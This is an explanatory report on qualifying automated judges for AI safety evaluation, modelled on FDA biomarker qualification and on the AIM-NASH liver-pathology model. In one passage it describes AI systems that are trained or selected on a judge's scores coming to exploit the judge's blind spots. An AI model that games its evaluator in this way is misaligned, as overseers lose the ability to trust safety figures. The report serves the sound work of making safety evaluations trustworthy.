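# Qualifying Automated Judges for a Specified Context of Use in AI Safety Evaluation

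## Automated judges, safety endpoints and what it means to qualify a measuring tool

An automated judge is a model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers and outside evaluators use judges in safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system behaves in harmful or dangerous ways. These tests can produce far more text than people have time to read. The judge's scores are used to calculate a reported figure, such as the share of conversations in which the system gave harmful help, and that figure may influence a company's decision about whether to release the system. If the judge scores outputs incorrectly, the safety claim based on those scores can also be wrong.

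Drug regulators have faced a similar problem. Clinical trials often rely on biomarkers, measurements such as blood pressure or the level of a protein in the blood, which indicate something harder to observe directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a procedure called qualification to decide whether drug developers may rely on a biomarker and for what purpose. Qualifying an automated judge would similarly mean deciding that evaluators can rely on its scores for one stated interpretation in stated circumstances. No published scheme adapts the whole procedure to AI safety evaluation. Work on medical AI supplies some of the parts, and the rest has to be worked out by analogy with drug regulation.

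### What a judge takes in and returns

The simplest judge is a classifier, a model trained on labeled examples of safe and unsafe text. It takes in a reply from the target system (the AI system under test), usually with the request that prompted it, and returns a number, commonly between 0 and 1. A reply that scores above a set threshold is labeled unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe replies but also flags more harmless ones. What counts as unsafe depends on the training examples, and an evaluator cannot determine that standard by inspecting the model.

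To use a language model with a rubric as a judge, the evaluator gives a general-purpose model written criteria, the text to grade and sometimes a few worked examples. The model returns a verdict in words or on a scale, often with a short explanation. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, define an AI judge in roughly this sense, as a model that grades another system's output against stated criteria and whose assessment people or other systems act on. This method has an advantage over a classifier because a specialist can read the criteria and object to them, but the model may not apply them as written.

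A preference judge takes in two replies to the same request and returns the better one. A variant called a reward model takes in a single reply and returns a score learned from many such comparisons. A preference judge returns one reply as better even when both contain harmful instructions, so it cannot count unsafe replies until someone adds a cut-off.

Some checks don't need a judge. A program can test dose arithmetic against a preset rule, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, or confirm that a record has reached a specified state. Judges are needed when grading requires interpretation, as it does for most questions about harmful help.

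The word "endpoint" comes from clinical trials, where it means the outcome investigators set out to measure. A safety endpoint is a defined safety figure that an AI evaluation reports. To define one, evaluators must decide what counts as harmful help and which conversations to include in the denominator.

Having people label every conversation would take too long when harmful help is rare. If a target system gives harmful help in one conversation in a thousand, finding about 50 such cases takes 50,000 conversations. At two minutes each, a single reader would need some 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work, without a second opinion on any label. The work would have to be repeated for each new version of the target system. Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one vendor whose software drafts clinical notes for more than a million patient encounters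 a week. People therefore usually label a modest sample, check the judge against it, and let the judge score the rest.

Replacing experts with an automated judge can change the result of an evaluation. When one openly available model replaced an expert panel in rating clinical texts, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of the pairwise comparisons.

### Counting a judge's errors

Checking a judge requires reference labels, which people assign to a sample of outputs, often with a set method for resolving their disagreements. For a yes-or-no question, each output falls into one of four cells, depending on its reference label and the judge's label. The figures below fit a constructed example by Abou Mrad and colleagues, in which clinicians and a judge each label 100 AI-written medical notes. A note is unsafe if it leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care.

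| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false positives (FP) | 50 |
| **Judge: safe** | 5 false negatives (FN) | 45 true negatives (TN) | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge flags, TP / (TP + FN), here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that it passes, TN / (TN + FP), also 90%. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are truly unsafe, (TP + FN) / 100, here 50%.

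Judge and clinicians agree on 90 of the 100 notes. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if the judge and the reference had each assigned labels at random, at their own overall rates. Both label half the notes unsafe, so pₑ = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

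If unsafe notes are rarer, at only 5 of the 100, and the judge again makes five misses and five false alarms, raw agreement is still 90%. Sensitivity is zero, because the judge missed all five unsafe notes. Chance agreement rises to (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.905, and kappa falls to about −0.05. The judge flags 5% of the notes, and 5% of the notes are unsafe, so an evaluation that reported only the flagged share would report the correct endpoint even though the judge found none of the unsafe notes.

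The same source describes a second pair of judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes, five of which are unsafe. Judge A flags nothing and so misses all five unsafe notes, while Judge B catches all five but also flags five safe ones. Kappa distinguishes the two judges, at 0 for A and about 0.64 for B. But because unsafe notes are rare, only half of the notes B flags are unsafe (a positive predictive value of 50%), even though its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is near 95%.

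Kappa is limited for safety work because it doesn't distinguish a missed harm from a false alarm. Its value stays the same if the judge's labels and the reference labels are swapped, so both errors count only as disagreements. Anyone who cares more about one error than the other needs the four counts.

### Repeating a verdict and being right

A judge is reliable if it returns the same verdict when it scores the same output again, or when an irrelevant detail changes, such as which of two replies comes first. Validity concerns whether the verdict is right about what the judge is meant to measure. A reliable judge may not be valid, since one that passes every output is perfectly consistent even if some of them should fail.

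Poor reliability can be a serious problem by itself. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in an audit of three commercial AI scribes (programs that write up a medical visit), changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. These percentages do not show which instruction was better, but such a large change is why evaluators have to freeze the model version, prompt, rubric, settings and threshold before they test a judge. The result is called a locked judge, and a validation study applies only to that configuration.

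Repeat runs will not reveal an error that a judge makes every time. Across eight judge designs, language models caught added or altered content in clinical notes well, but they were little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed. Detection of omissions stayed near chance when the judges were told to check for completeness, and partly recovered only when the procedure compared each fact in the transcript with the note, one at a time. Adding a second judge may not help much either. In an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system, judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, so high agreement between judges would have been evidence of consistency but rather poor evidence of correctness.

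In that pediatric evaluation, the judges agreed with physicians when they rated answers on a graded safety scale, but when given a pass/fail prompt, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. An evaluator who had validated them on the scale and then used them as a pass/fail gate would have let through nearly all the unsafe answers. Validity applies to a particular use of a score, so calling a judge "validated" is incomplete without naming that use. Drug regulation has built its procedure around this principle.

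### How FDA decides that a biomarker is good enough

Congress gave qualification its present legal form in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, titled *Qualification of drug development tools* in the U.S. Code, covers biomarkers, assessments of patients' symptoms and functioning, and any other method or measure that the Secretary of Health and Human Services determines aids drug development. Regulators have qualified one AI model, AIM-NASH, to help pathologists score liver biopsies.

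Congress defined a tool's context of use as the circumstances in which people will use it to develop drugs and review them. It defined qualification as a determination that a tool and its proposed context of use "can be relied upon to have a specific interpretation and application". FDA therefore qualifies a tool only for a particular use. When it qualifies a blood test, for example, it accepts the result as a sign of one thing, for one purpose, and any developer may then use the test for that purpose. The applicant submits a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, and finally the full package of evidence, so FDA can object to a study design before the results are in.

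FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), a draft guidance for industry and the agency's own staff, describes what the evidence should look like. Its framework has four parts: the need for the biomarker, the context of use, the potential benefits and the potential risks. To establish need, the applicant describes what existing tools cannot do. The applicant then states the context of use, which consists of one of seven categories of biomarker (diagnostic, prognostic, safety and so on) and the proposed use, which may include the purpose, the stage of drug development and the population. Each submission covers a single context, and FDA suggests starting with a narrow one if data are limited. For example, a biomarker might first help to choose a dose and only later, with more evidence, serve as the endpoint of a trial.

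The risk analysis starts from the possibility that the biomarker does not indicate what people think it does. Trial participants may come to harm if a safety biomarker misses early signs of poisoning, and a useful drug may never reach patients if the biomarker signals poisoning where there is none. Developers can reduce both risks by continuing to run the older safety checks alongside the biomarker.

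This balance leads to the rule that matters most for judges: the more serious the consequences of a wrong decision, the stronger the evidence must be. The Biomarkers Consortium's *Framework for Defining Evidentiary Criteria for Biomarker Qualification* (2016), a white paper that FDA drew on, gives several examples. A biomarker used only to balance the arms of a trial usually needs minimal evidence, since a failure wastes only the money spent on the assay. One that selects patients likely to respond needs a moderate level, because its failure can ruin the trial. A surrogate endpoint, a marker that replaces the clinical result itself, needs a high level, because an error can put an ineffective drug on the market. Similarly, for safety biomarkers, the consortium asks for a moderate level of evidence when a new test for organ injury runs alongside the traditional ones and a high level when it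 is meant to replace them. Broader claims also need more evidence, so a claim about the safety of a whole patient needs more than a claim about part of one organ.

The Biomarkers Consortium traces part of this thinking to a 2006 proposal by Williams and colleagues, under which the extra benefit from a biomarker's true results must exceed the extra harm from its false ones. For a judge, the harm side of that comparison can be written down. With prevalence π, and with C₁ and C₂ for the costs of a miss and of a false alarm, the expected cost per scored output is

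π × (1 − sensitivity) × C₁ + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × C₂

Judge A from the earlier example does an average harm of 0.05 × C₁ per note, and judge B does 0.05 × C₂. They make the same number of errors, so B is the better judge exactly when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The consortium found the 2006 proposal helpful as a way to think but of limited practical use, because nobody can measure "societal harm" with much precision, so it settled for rough levels of evidence. An AI evaluator who tries to put a number on the harm from one missed piece of weapons advice faces the same problem. To use the formula, though, the evaluator still has to state which error is worse and by roughly how much.

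Both FDA and the consortium accept weaker evidence where the need is great, for instance where a fatal disease has no treatment and inaction would cause serious harm. This part of the rule applies less well to AI judges. A developer can nearly always claim such a need, because there are always more outputs than people can read. If that claim justified weaker evidence, the standard would be low for nearly every judge. In medicine, the argument depends on the patient who bears the risk also standing to benefit. The developer is the main beneficiary of a cheap judge, while the public bears much of the risk, so need seems a poor reason to accept weaker evidence for a judge that determines whether a model can be released.

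#### Two kinds of validation

FDA divides the evidence into analytical and clinical validation. Analytical validation establishes that the test's technical performance is acceptable, including its accuracy and reproducibility. It covers the sample and its handling, the assay, and the method for interpreting the reading, down to reagent lots and software versions. Clinical validation establishes that the biomarker is useful, meaning that its relationship with the outcome of interest is acceptable for the context of use. FDA states explicitly that analytical validation does not establish this. The applicant has to connect the biomarker with how a person feels, functions or survives, preferably with data from several independent sources and a plausible biological explanation.

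A laboratory could measure a protein to three decimal places and learn nothing about the patient's prospects. A noisy assay can also hide a real relationship between the protein and the patient's outcome. The two kinds of validation depend on each other because developers need a reliable test before they can choose a cut-off, and they need the cut-off before they can finish validating the test. How far the two can be judged separately remains unsettled. *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026), a preliminary list of policy proposals from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, includes a request for FDA to clarify how it can evaluate a measurement tool separately from the biomarker's intended use.

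#### No fixed number, and no final text

FDA says there are "no set quantitative criteria" for how strong the relationship between biomarker and outcome must be. Threshold values for sensitivity and specificity can add confidence, as can a biological rationale or a second study with the same result, but the agency weighs them together, case by case. Drug regulation therefore doesn't provide a minimum kappa that an automated judge must meet.

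The guidance is also still a draft. FDA invited comments until February 11, 2019, and said that it expected to issue a revised draft to meet a requirement of the Cures Act. No revised or final version appears to have followed, and in August 2026 FDA still listed the 2018 text as a draft and "not for implementation". FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), a February list of the new and revised drafts its drug center planned for the year, has no entry on biomarker qualification. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported four additions to the list in July, none of them on the subject. The agenda does not bind FDA and omits plans to finalize existing drafts, so the absence suggests, but does not establish, that FDA had no new version planned for 2026.

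Applicants complain about the uncertainty. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), prepared by a working group with many members from drug companies, attributes the program's thin record partly to unclear evidence requirements and asks for formal tiers of evidence tied to risk. Companies that want qualifications have an obvious interest in a clearer and shorter process. Regulators told the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy that unequal outcomes may reflect real differences in disease, evidence and stakes. Both explanations can be true. For judges, Abou Mrad and colleagues take a sensible middle position, in which the team sets a separate threshold for each intended use before it sees the results. If the team could set the threshold afterward, a developer could choose one it already knew its judge would meet.

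### Where the analogy holds and where it is loose

The correspondence below applies the regulatory idea to automated judges. FDA wrote its framework for biomarkers and does not mention judges of AI outputs in it.

| FDA's framework | Counterpart for a judge | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Why people cannot label the whole endpoint, and what existing judges lack | Close, but easy to plead |
| Context of use | The endpoint, the target systems and conversations, and the decision that the scores inform | Close |
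| Benefits and risks | The consequences of missed harm and of false alarms | Close |
| Analytical validation | Whether the locked judge repeats itself and reproduces reference labels under the rubric | Close |
| Clinical validation | Whether "unsafe" under the rubric corresponds to harm in the world | Loose |

On this reading, most of what AI developers call judge validation is analytical. Comparing a judge with human raters who use the same rubric shows whether the judge applies the rubric as they do, but not whether the rubric covers the right things. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI scribe's note that omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no item on follow-up instructions, the judge and clinicians can agree on every item and still pass the note.

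Clinical validation checks a tool's scores against what happened afterwards, and this is where the analogy between clinical tools and automated judges is weakest. The American College of Surgeons built its surgical risk calculator, which predicts death and complications, from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, and those records include each patient's outcome. A reply that explains how to culture a pathogen usually has no outcome to check, because most people who receive one will do nothing with it and evaluators cannot wait to see who does. Calling such a reply "unsafe" is therefore a judgment by informed people about what it could lead to. A few harms can be checked more directly, such as attack code that either runs or fails. Evaluators should use those cases where they can, though a judge's success on them is weak evidence of how well it judges harms that can't be checked.

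Medical researchers also have to work with imperfect reference standards. They compare new tests for drug-induced kidney injury with serum creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which FDA acknowledges is neither highly sensitive nor highly specific for such injury. Where the standard is poor or missing, the agency considers the totality of the available data. For an automated judge, that might include labels from more than one expert panel, the subset of harms with checkable results, and reports of real incidents. The terms used to report a judge's performance should also reflect the weakness of the standard. Abou Mrad and colleagues reserve "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with adjudicated labels that were fixed in advance and independently of the judge. When human ratings are only a point of comparison, they recommend reporting positive and negative percent agreement,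 which are the same fractions but don't imply that the human ratings are correct.

A second mismatch concerns what is being qualified. FDA treats a biomarker as conceptually independent of the method that measures it, so blood pressure is the same quantity whichever cuff is used. An automated judge seems to combine the biomarker and the method. It is cleaner to treat the rubric's definition of "unsafe" as the biomarker and the judge as the test that measures it. Replacing the judge model is then like changing an assay, after which Friends of Cancer Research would have developers re-establish analytical validity but keep the clinical evidence. Rewriting the rubric also calls into question the counterpart of that clinical evidence. This separation hardly works for a classifier or a reward model, because the definition exists only inside the trained model.

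Finally, AI systems can come to fit their judges, whereas a kidney does not adjust to the creatinine assay. This can happen because developers train systems on a judge's scores or keep whichever version scores best, and Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that such selection favors errors the judge fails to detect. They cite a study in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the judge, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Evidence that a judge scores ordinary outputs correctly therefore does not show that it correctly scores outputs selected using its scores.

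## A model that regulators have qualified to help score an endpoint

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, until recently called NASH) is a liver disease in which fat buildup causes inflammation and scarring. Trials of new MASH drugs often rely on biopsies, in which pathologists grade a small piece of each patient's liver. The grades are used to decide who may enter the trial and whether the drug worked. AIM-NASH, a group of neural networks built by the Boston company PathAI, produces the same kinds of grades from a digital image. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted an opinion qualifying the model in February 2025, its first such opinion on an AI-based method. FDA (2025) announced its own qualification on December 8. PathAI (2025) has since renamed the model AIM-MASH AI Assist to match the disease's new name.

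AIM-NASH has much the same function as an automated judge, although it scores tissue rather than the outputs of another AI system. It applies a written rubric that experts would otherwise apply by hand, and a trial's endpoint can depend on its scores.

### The rubric and the model

A pathologist gives each biopsy four grades: steatosis (fat) from 0 to 3, lobular inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4, where 4 means cirrhosis. The first three grades add up to an activity score from 0 to 8, and many trials admit only patients who score at least 4.

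Experts often disagree about these grades. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), a set of answers to EMA's questions, cites a study in which specialists marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide and agreed unanimously on only one. Drug companies therefore often have two central pathologists grade each biopsy, with a third to settle disagreements.

To train the model, PathAI collected more than 100,000 annotations in which pathologists marked features on slide images. A first set of networks learned from these to label every pixel. A second set learned from whole-slide grades by ten liver pathologists to turn the resulting map of features into the four grades. During training, the second set also estimated how far each pathologist tended to grade high or low, and it leaves out those offsets when it grades new slides. This removes the differences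 among the ten pathologists but not an error that they share.

### How the claim narrowed

PathAI began with a much larger claim. In 2020 it sent FDA a *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* whose title presented the model's scores as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint". By 2023 it was asking EMA to qualify "a monitoring biomarker as an adjunctive tool" for patients at any stage of fibrosis and with any activity score. EMA asked PathAI to justify that wording. PathAI revised the statement to call the model an aid to "the pathologist", but EMA objected again because the statement did not define who the pathologist was or describe the model's use in a trial clearly enough. EMA then wrote its own version, which PathAI accepted unchanged in January 2024 in its second reply, the *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*.

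The final context of use in EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the model as "an aid to a single central pathologist". It covers phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, where the model may help with enrollment and with primary or secondary outcomes that depend on histology. The pathologist must confirm that the sample is fit to grade, look for other findings, and take an active role by "accepting or rejecting each of the NAS components and fibrosis stage" (NAS is the activity score). Laboratories should scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner. EMA excluded using the model to assess progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final endpoint, because PathAI had not designed its studies to confirm that use. FDA's qualification has a similar scope, which PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes as enrollment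 and endpoint histology for accelerated approval.

These limits follow the evidence fairly closely. PathAI had tested only the Aperio AT2, in a study of 159 cases that compared reading slides on a screen with reading them under a microscope. The word "single" also matters, because a trial that would have paid for a panel of three pathologists can use one pathologist and AIM-NASH instead.

### Tests before the lock

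PathAI first tested the finished model on an internal test set of 632 cases from a trial that was not used in training. The model's agreement with the consensus of three pathologists, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, compared with 0.33 to 0.60 between pairs of pathologists. PathAI had not documented its acceptance criteria before this test, as EMA notes, so it could not show that it had set them before seeing the results.

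PathAI did write down the criteria for the next step, a held-out test on slides from two further trials of different drugs. It chose 250 cases to get about 50 at each stage of fibrosis, and pathologists could grade 231 of them for the activity score and 220 for fibrosis. The model passed on all four features. It came closest to failing on inflammation, where its kappa against the consensus was 0.50, compared with 0.45 between pairs of pathologists.

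Both tests favored the model because they compared its agreement with a consensus to the agreement between individual pathologists. A consensus usually varies less than a single reader, so even a pathologist of average skill might agree better with the consensus than with a colleague. The later studies corrected this by measuring both the model and individual pathologists against the same expert panel.

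PathAI locked the model after the held-out test, although the company had moved from version 1.0.0 to version 1.1.0 during the evaluation, rated the change as low-risk and did not repeat the test. It then installed the model on the platform that trials would use and ran 20 sets of slides through it, requiring the same grades as before. This check revealed a fault that ran the algorithm twice on one sample, and engineers fixed it.

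### A floor set by human disagreement

The main accuracy study tested the model without a pathologist on 607 biopsies from three trials, none of which had been used in training. PathAI set the reference grades with two panels, each made up of two liver pathologists and a third who broke ties without knowing what the others had disagreed about. At least three other pathologists graded each biopsy individually.

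Because the grades are ordered, PathAI used a linearly weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two grades as twice as bad as a disagreement of one:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ |i − j| × oᵢⱼ) / (Σ |i − j| × eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of biopsies that the model grades i and the panel grades j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Some earlier studies squared the difference between grades, which penalizes near misses less and tends to give higher values. PathAI first told EMA that two well-known studies of pathologists had used linear weights, but corrected this in its second reply. EMA left the error in its final opinion, so its comparisons with those two studies probably make AIM-NASH look weaker than it was.

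The floor was relative to how well individual pathologists agreed with the panel. For each feature, PathAI subtracted the individual pathologists' kappa with the panel from the model's. The model passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for that difference lay above −0.1. This is a non-inferiority test, and evaluators can run the same kind of test on a language-model judge.

PathAI gave two arguments for a margin of 0.1. The first was that people commonly interpret kappa in bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.1 is half a band. The second was that agreement between expert pathologists varied by about that much from pair to pair. Across the three pairs in the held-out test, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 for fibrosis, from 0.30 to 0.45 for ballooning and from 0.48 to 0.66 for steatosis. For inflammation it ranged only from 0.41 to 0.49, which is less than the margin,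 and PathAI left inflammation out of this argument. EMA had discussed the margin with the company in earlier advice and found the justification acceptable.

Neither argument shows how a loss of 0.1 would affect a trial. The bands are a convention, and the spread among pathologists shows only that the existing method is inconsistent by that amount. PathAI could have tied the margin to the decision that the grades inform by simulating how often a trial would reach the wrong conclusion at each level of agreement.

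| Feature | Model with panel | Individual pathologists with panel | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.679 | 0.724 | −0.045 (−0.095 to 0.006) |
| Inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.010 (−0.063 to 0.104) |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.168 (0.098 to 0.252) |
| Fibrosis | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.024 (−0.023 to 0.088) |

The model passed on every feature and was clearly better than individual pathologists on ballooning, the feature they find hardest. On steatosis it passed by only 0.005. EMA asked PathAI to account for missing grades, and under the assumptions most favorable to the pathologists, the model narrowly failed on steatosis (p = 0.052).

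Some grades were too rare to test properly. Only 15 of 593 biopsies had no inflammation, and only 21 of 583 had no fibrosis. PathAI replied that MASH trials seldom enroll people with such mild disease. EMA accepted this explanation for biopsies taken after treatment but not fully for screening, which also includes patients whom the trial will turn away. PathAI could have added more mild cases.

### Repeating a grade

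The model always gives the same grades to the same image. But rescanning a slide produces a slightly different image, so PathAI also scanned about 150 slides on three separate days with one scanner and one operator. It set a goal of 85% exact agreement because agreement among pathologists in published studies was lower than that. Agreement between days exceeded the goal for all four features, ranging from 93% to 96%.

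Results were weaker when three sites scanned the same slides, each with its own operator and its own Aperio AT2.

| Feature | Model, across three sites (95% confidence interval) | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 85.6% (80.8 to 90.0) | 70.3% |
| Inflammation | 84.7% (80.0 to 89.1) | 45.3% |
| Ballooning | 91.2% (87.2 to 94.9) | 55.6% |
| Fibrosis | 86.8% (82.3 to 91.1) | 61.5% |

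Only ballooning beat 85% by a statistically significant amount. PathAI pointed out that some slides were up to five years old and that, in a real trial, a pathologist could ask for a new stain or scan. It also noted that the model was still far more consistent than people. These points are reasonable, but the study still missed a goal the company had set for itself. EMA followed PathAI's argument and agreed that trials should standardize staining and scanning as far as possible.

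PathAI missed another goal with its overlays, colored maps that show the pathologist where the model has found each feature. For each feature, the lower confidence limit for the percentage of occurrences identified correctly had to be above 85%. For ballooning, the maps identified 87% correctly, but the lower limit was 83%. One of the three pathologists counted cells as ballooned that the other two and the model did not. EMA concluded that the study had formally failed, but expected little effect on the tool's validity because the pathologist also reads the slide.

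### Adding the pathologist

The final study tested the model as trials would use it. Six pathologists reviewed the model's grades on 1,501 cases from three trials, and eight others graded without the model. The comparison was still with an expert panel, not with patients' later outcomes, though EMA and PathAI call this clinical validation.

| Feature | Individual pathologists | Model alone | Pathologist assisted by model |
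|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

All figures are weighted kappas measuring agreement with the panel. Assisted pathologists were statistically superior to unassisted ones on inflammation and ballooning, and met the minimum on steatosis and fibrosis.

The model was "superior" on inflammation mainly because the pathologists did worse than in the study of about 600 biopsies. In that study, the model scored 0.412 and individual pathologists 0.402. Here the model's score hardly changed, but the pathologists' score fell to 0.297. PathAI attributed the change to a larger and more varied set of cases. That may be right, but a floor defined only by human performance drops whenever the humans do worse. With pathologists at 0.297 and a large enough sample, a model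 scoring just over 0.2 could have passed, and PathAI classifies anything below 0.2 as chance agreement.

The choice of human baseline also matters. EMA pointed out that in trials the assisted pathologist would replace a panel, not an individual, and asked for a more relevant comparison. PathAI responded by combining three individual readers into a makeshift panel. Assisted pathologists did worse than this panel on steatosis (0.676 against 0.743), fibrosis (0.655 against 0.719) and inflammation (0.422 against 0.443), and better only on ballooning (0.563 against 0.522). The differences were all within the margin of 0.1. PathAI ran this analysis only after EMA's question, and it supports a more modest conclusion than the main study: one pathologist with AIM-NASH is roughly as accurate as three without it, and probably slightly less accurate on most features.

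The table also shows that the pathologist's review added almost nothing to measured accuracy. EMA noticed this and asked for data to justify the review. PathAI had none and argued that a pathologist protects against errors under conditions the studies did not include, such as a drug with a new mechanism or a different staining method. The pathologist also checks whether the sample is adequate and looks for other diseases, which the model cannot do.

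The workflow explains much of the result. If the pathologist's own grade is within one point of the model's, the model's grade stands. The pathologist can reject it only if the two grades differ by two points, and a second pathologist then reviews the slide. If the two pathologists still disagree, the first one's grades are final. In the study, pathologists differed from the model by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two grades in fewer than 2%. Ballooning has only three grades, so the pathologist can overrule the model only when one grade is the minimum and the other is the maximum. The same rule helps explain why assisted pathologists agreed almost perfectly with one another, with kappas of 0.91 to 1, because in nearly every case they were signing off on the model's grade.

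A one-stage error matters in a MASH trial because many trials count an improvement of one fibrosis stage as success. The model's errors also tended toward higher stages. Assisted pathologists agreed with the panel on 34.7% of the 170 biopsies it placed at stage 1, compared with 60.0% for pathologists working alone. They placed 62 of those biopsies at stage 2 when assisted, which would have made some patients eligible for trials that exclude stage 1. Assisted pathologists also placed 128 of the 384 stage 2 biopsies at stage 3. In a secondary analysis that grouped stages 0 and 1, the lower confidence limit fell to −0.129, below the floor. EMA considered it debatable whether the model's weakness at stage 1 was systematic or due to chance.

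PathAI checked for consequences in about 350 patients who had biopsies before and after treatment. The panel found that fibrosis had improved in 21.2% of patients, and assisted pathologists found improvement in 24.4%, the same as the average for individual pathologists. The company saw no sign that the model hid responses to treatment. However, in 22% of cases, assisted pathologists and the panel disagreed about whether the patient had improved, so the similar totals partly reflect errors that canceled out. Those errors might not cancel out in a trial with a different mix of patients.

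### Why EMA qualified it anyway

The poor quality of the existing method counted heavily in EMA's decision. EMA compared AIM-NASH with pathologists, who gave the same inflammation grade less than half the time, rather than with a true measurement of disease. The model met the minimum standard on all four main features in both large studies, with its clearest gains where pathologists are least consistent. Consistency has its own value in a trial because a reader whose standards drift between the first biopsy and the last can create an apparent drug effect or hide a real one. FDA explained its decision more simply, saying that pathologists assisted by AIM-NASH matched expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

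PathAI also rescored five finished trials with the model, the first four without any review by a pathologist. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the model's grades showed a statistically significant effect that the original pathologist's grades did not. In a semaglutide trial, they showed a clearer relationship between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses. A phase 3 trial of resmetirom reached the same conclusion with either set of grades. Because the changes went in both directions, EMA saw no reason to suspect a systematic bias. But five trials can't rule out a small bias, and nobody knows whether the effect that only the model's grades showed in the pegbelfermin trial was real.

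Some evidence links the model's scores to patients' later health. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a paper on the model's development, reports that a continuous version of the scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or stage 4 fibrosis survived without their disease progressing. The qualification did not depend on this result, and it covers the ordinary whole-number grades rather than the continuous scores. Because regulators already accepted biopsy grades as trial endpoints, PathAI had to show that its model applied an established scale but did not have to justify the scale itself. Developers of safety judges usually have no established scale to use.

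The pathologist's role made the remaining weaknesses easier to accept. FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation", and EMA relied on their review when it excused the overlay result and some gaps in the training data. Their review protects against bad slides, unexpected diseases and gross errors, but only weakly against one-grade errors, which are by far the most common kind. EMA advised drug developers to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use only the model's grades for the slides that pathologists rejected, but that check doesn't cover the one-grade disagreements in which the model's grade stood.

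### The lock and the rules for changes

EMA's qualification applies only to the locked model. PathAI classifies every proposed change as major or minor, and a major change requires new validation. The company counts a change as major if it affects safety or effectiveness, and its examples include a new context of use, launch in a new country, new features, different quality checks and different equipment. By the time of EMA's review, PathAI had already made three further updates, versions 1.2.1, 1.3.1 and 1.4. It rated all three low-risk, partly after retesting a limited number of slides, and EMA agreed.

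EMA asked who would notice if small changes to the model added up. PathAI promised to assess each change together with all the changes since its last submission to a regulator. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so it gave much of the responsibility to drug companies. Any company that applies to sell a drug after using AIM-NASH in its trials must document every change to the model since qualification, including minor ones. If several major changes accumulate, EMA recommends discussing whether to qualify the tool again. Safety judges will need a comparable rule, probably one that works faster, because their developers replace models far more often.

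A locked model can also become less accurate as staining methods and scanners change, or if trials start to enroll patients with milder disease, whom the validation studies barely covered. PathAI plans to compare the model's grades with expert consensus during real trials, collect extra cases at the rare grades, and track how often pathologists differ from the model by one point or by two. The company will do this monitoring itself and report to EMA any change in performance that could affect the tool's safety or effectiveness. EMA supported the plan in principle, but warned that nobody yet has a satisfactory quantitative method for managing this kind of decline.

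## Stating the context of use for a safety judge

EMA objected to PathAI's statement of use partly because it didn't make clear who "the pathologist" was. A statement for a safety judge needs to be at least as exact as EMA required, since evaluators will choose their samples, reference labels and pass marks to fit it. If the statement covers forty languages, they need reference labels in all forty or a good reason for covering fewer.

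FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026) limits a biomarker's context-of-use statement to 500 characters and requires the same wording throughout a submission. The suggested template covers the biomarker's category, its purpose, the target population and the type of study. Applicants also supply a decision tree with any cut-offs. One of FDA's sample statements concerns GLDH, an enzyme that indicates liver injury. It restricts the use of GLDH to trial participants in whom muscle damage has already raised the usual liver enzymes, requires the standard liver tests alongside it, and notes that nobody has studied it in patients with existing liver disease.

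### The fields

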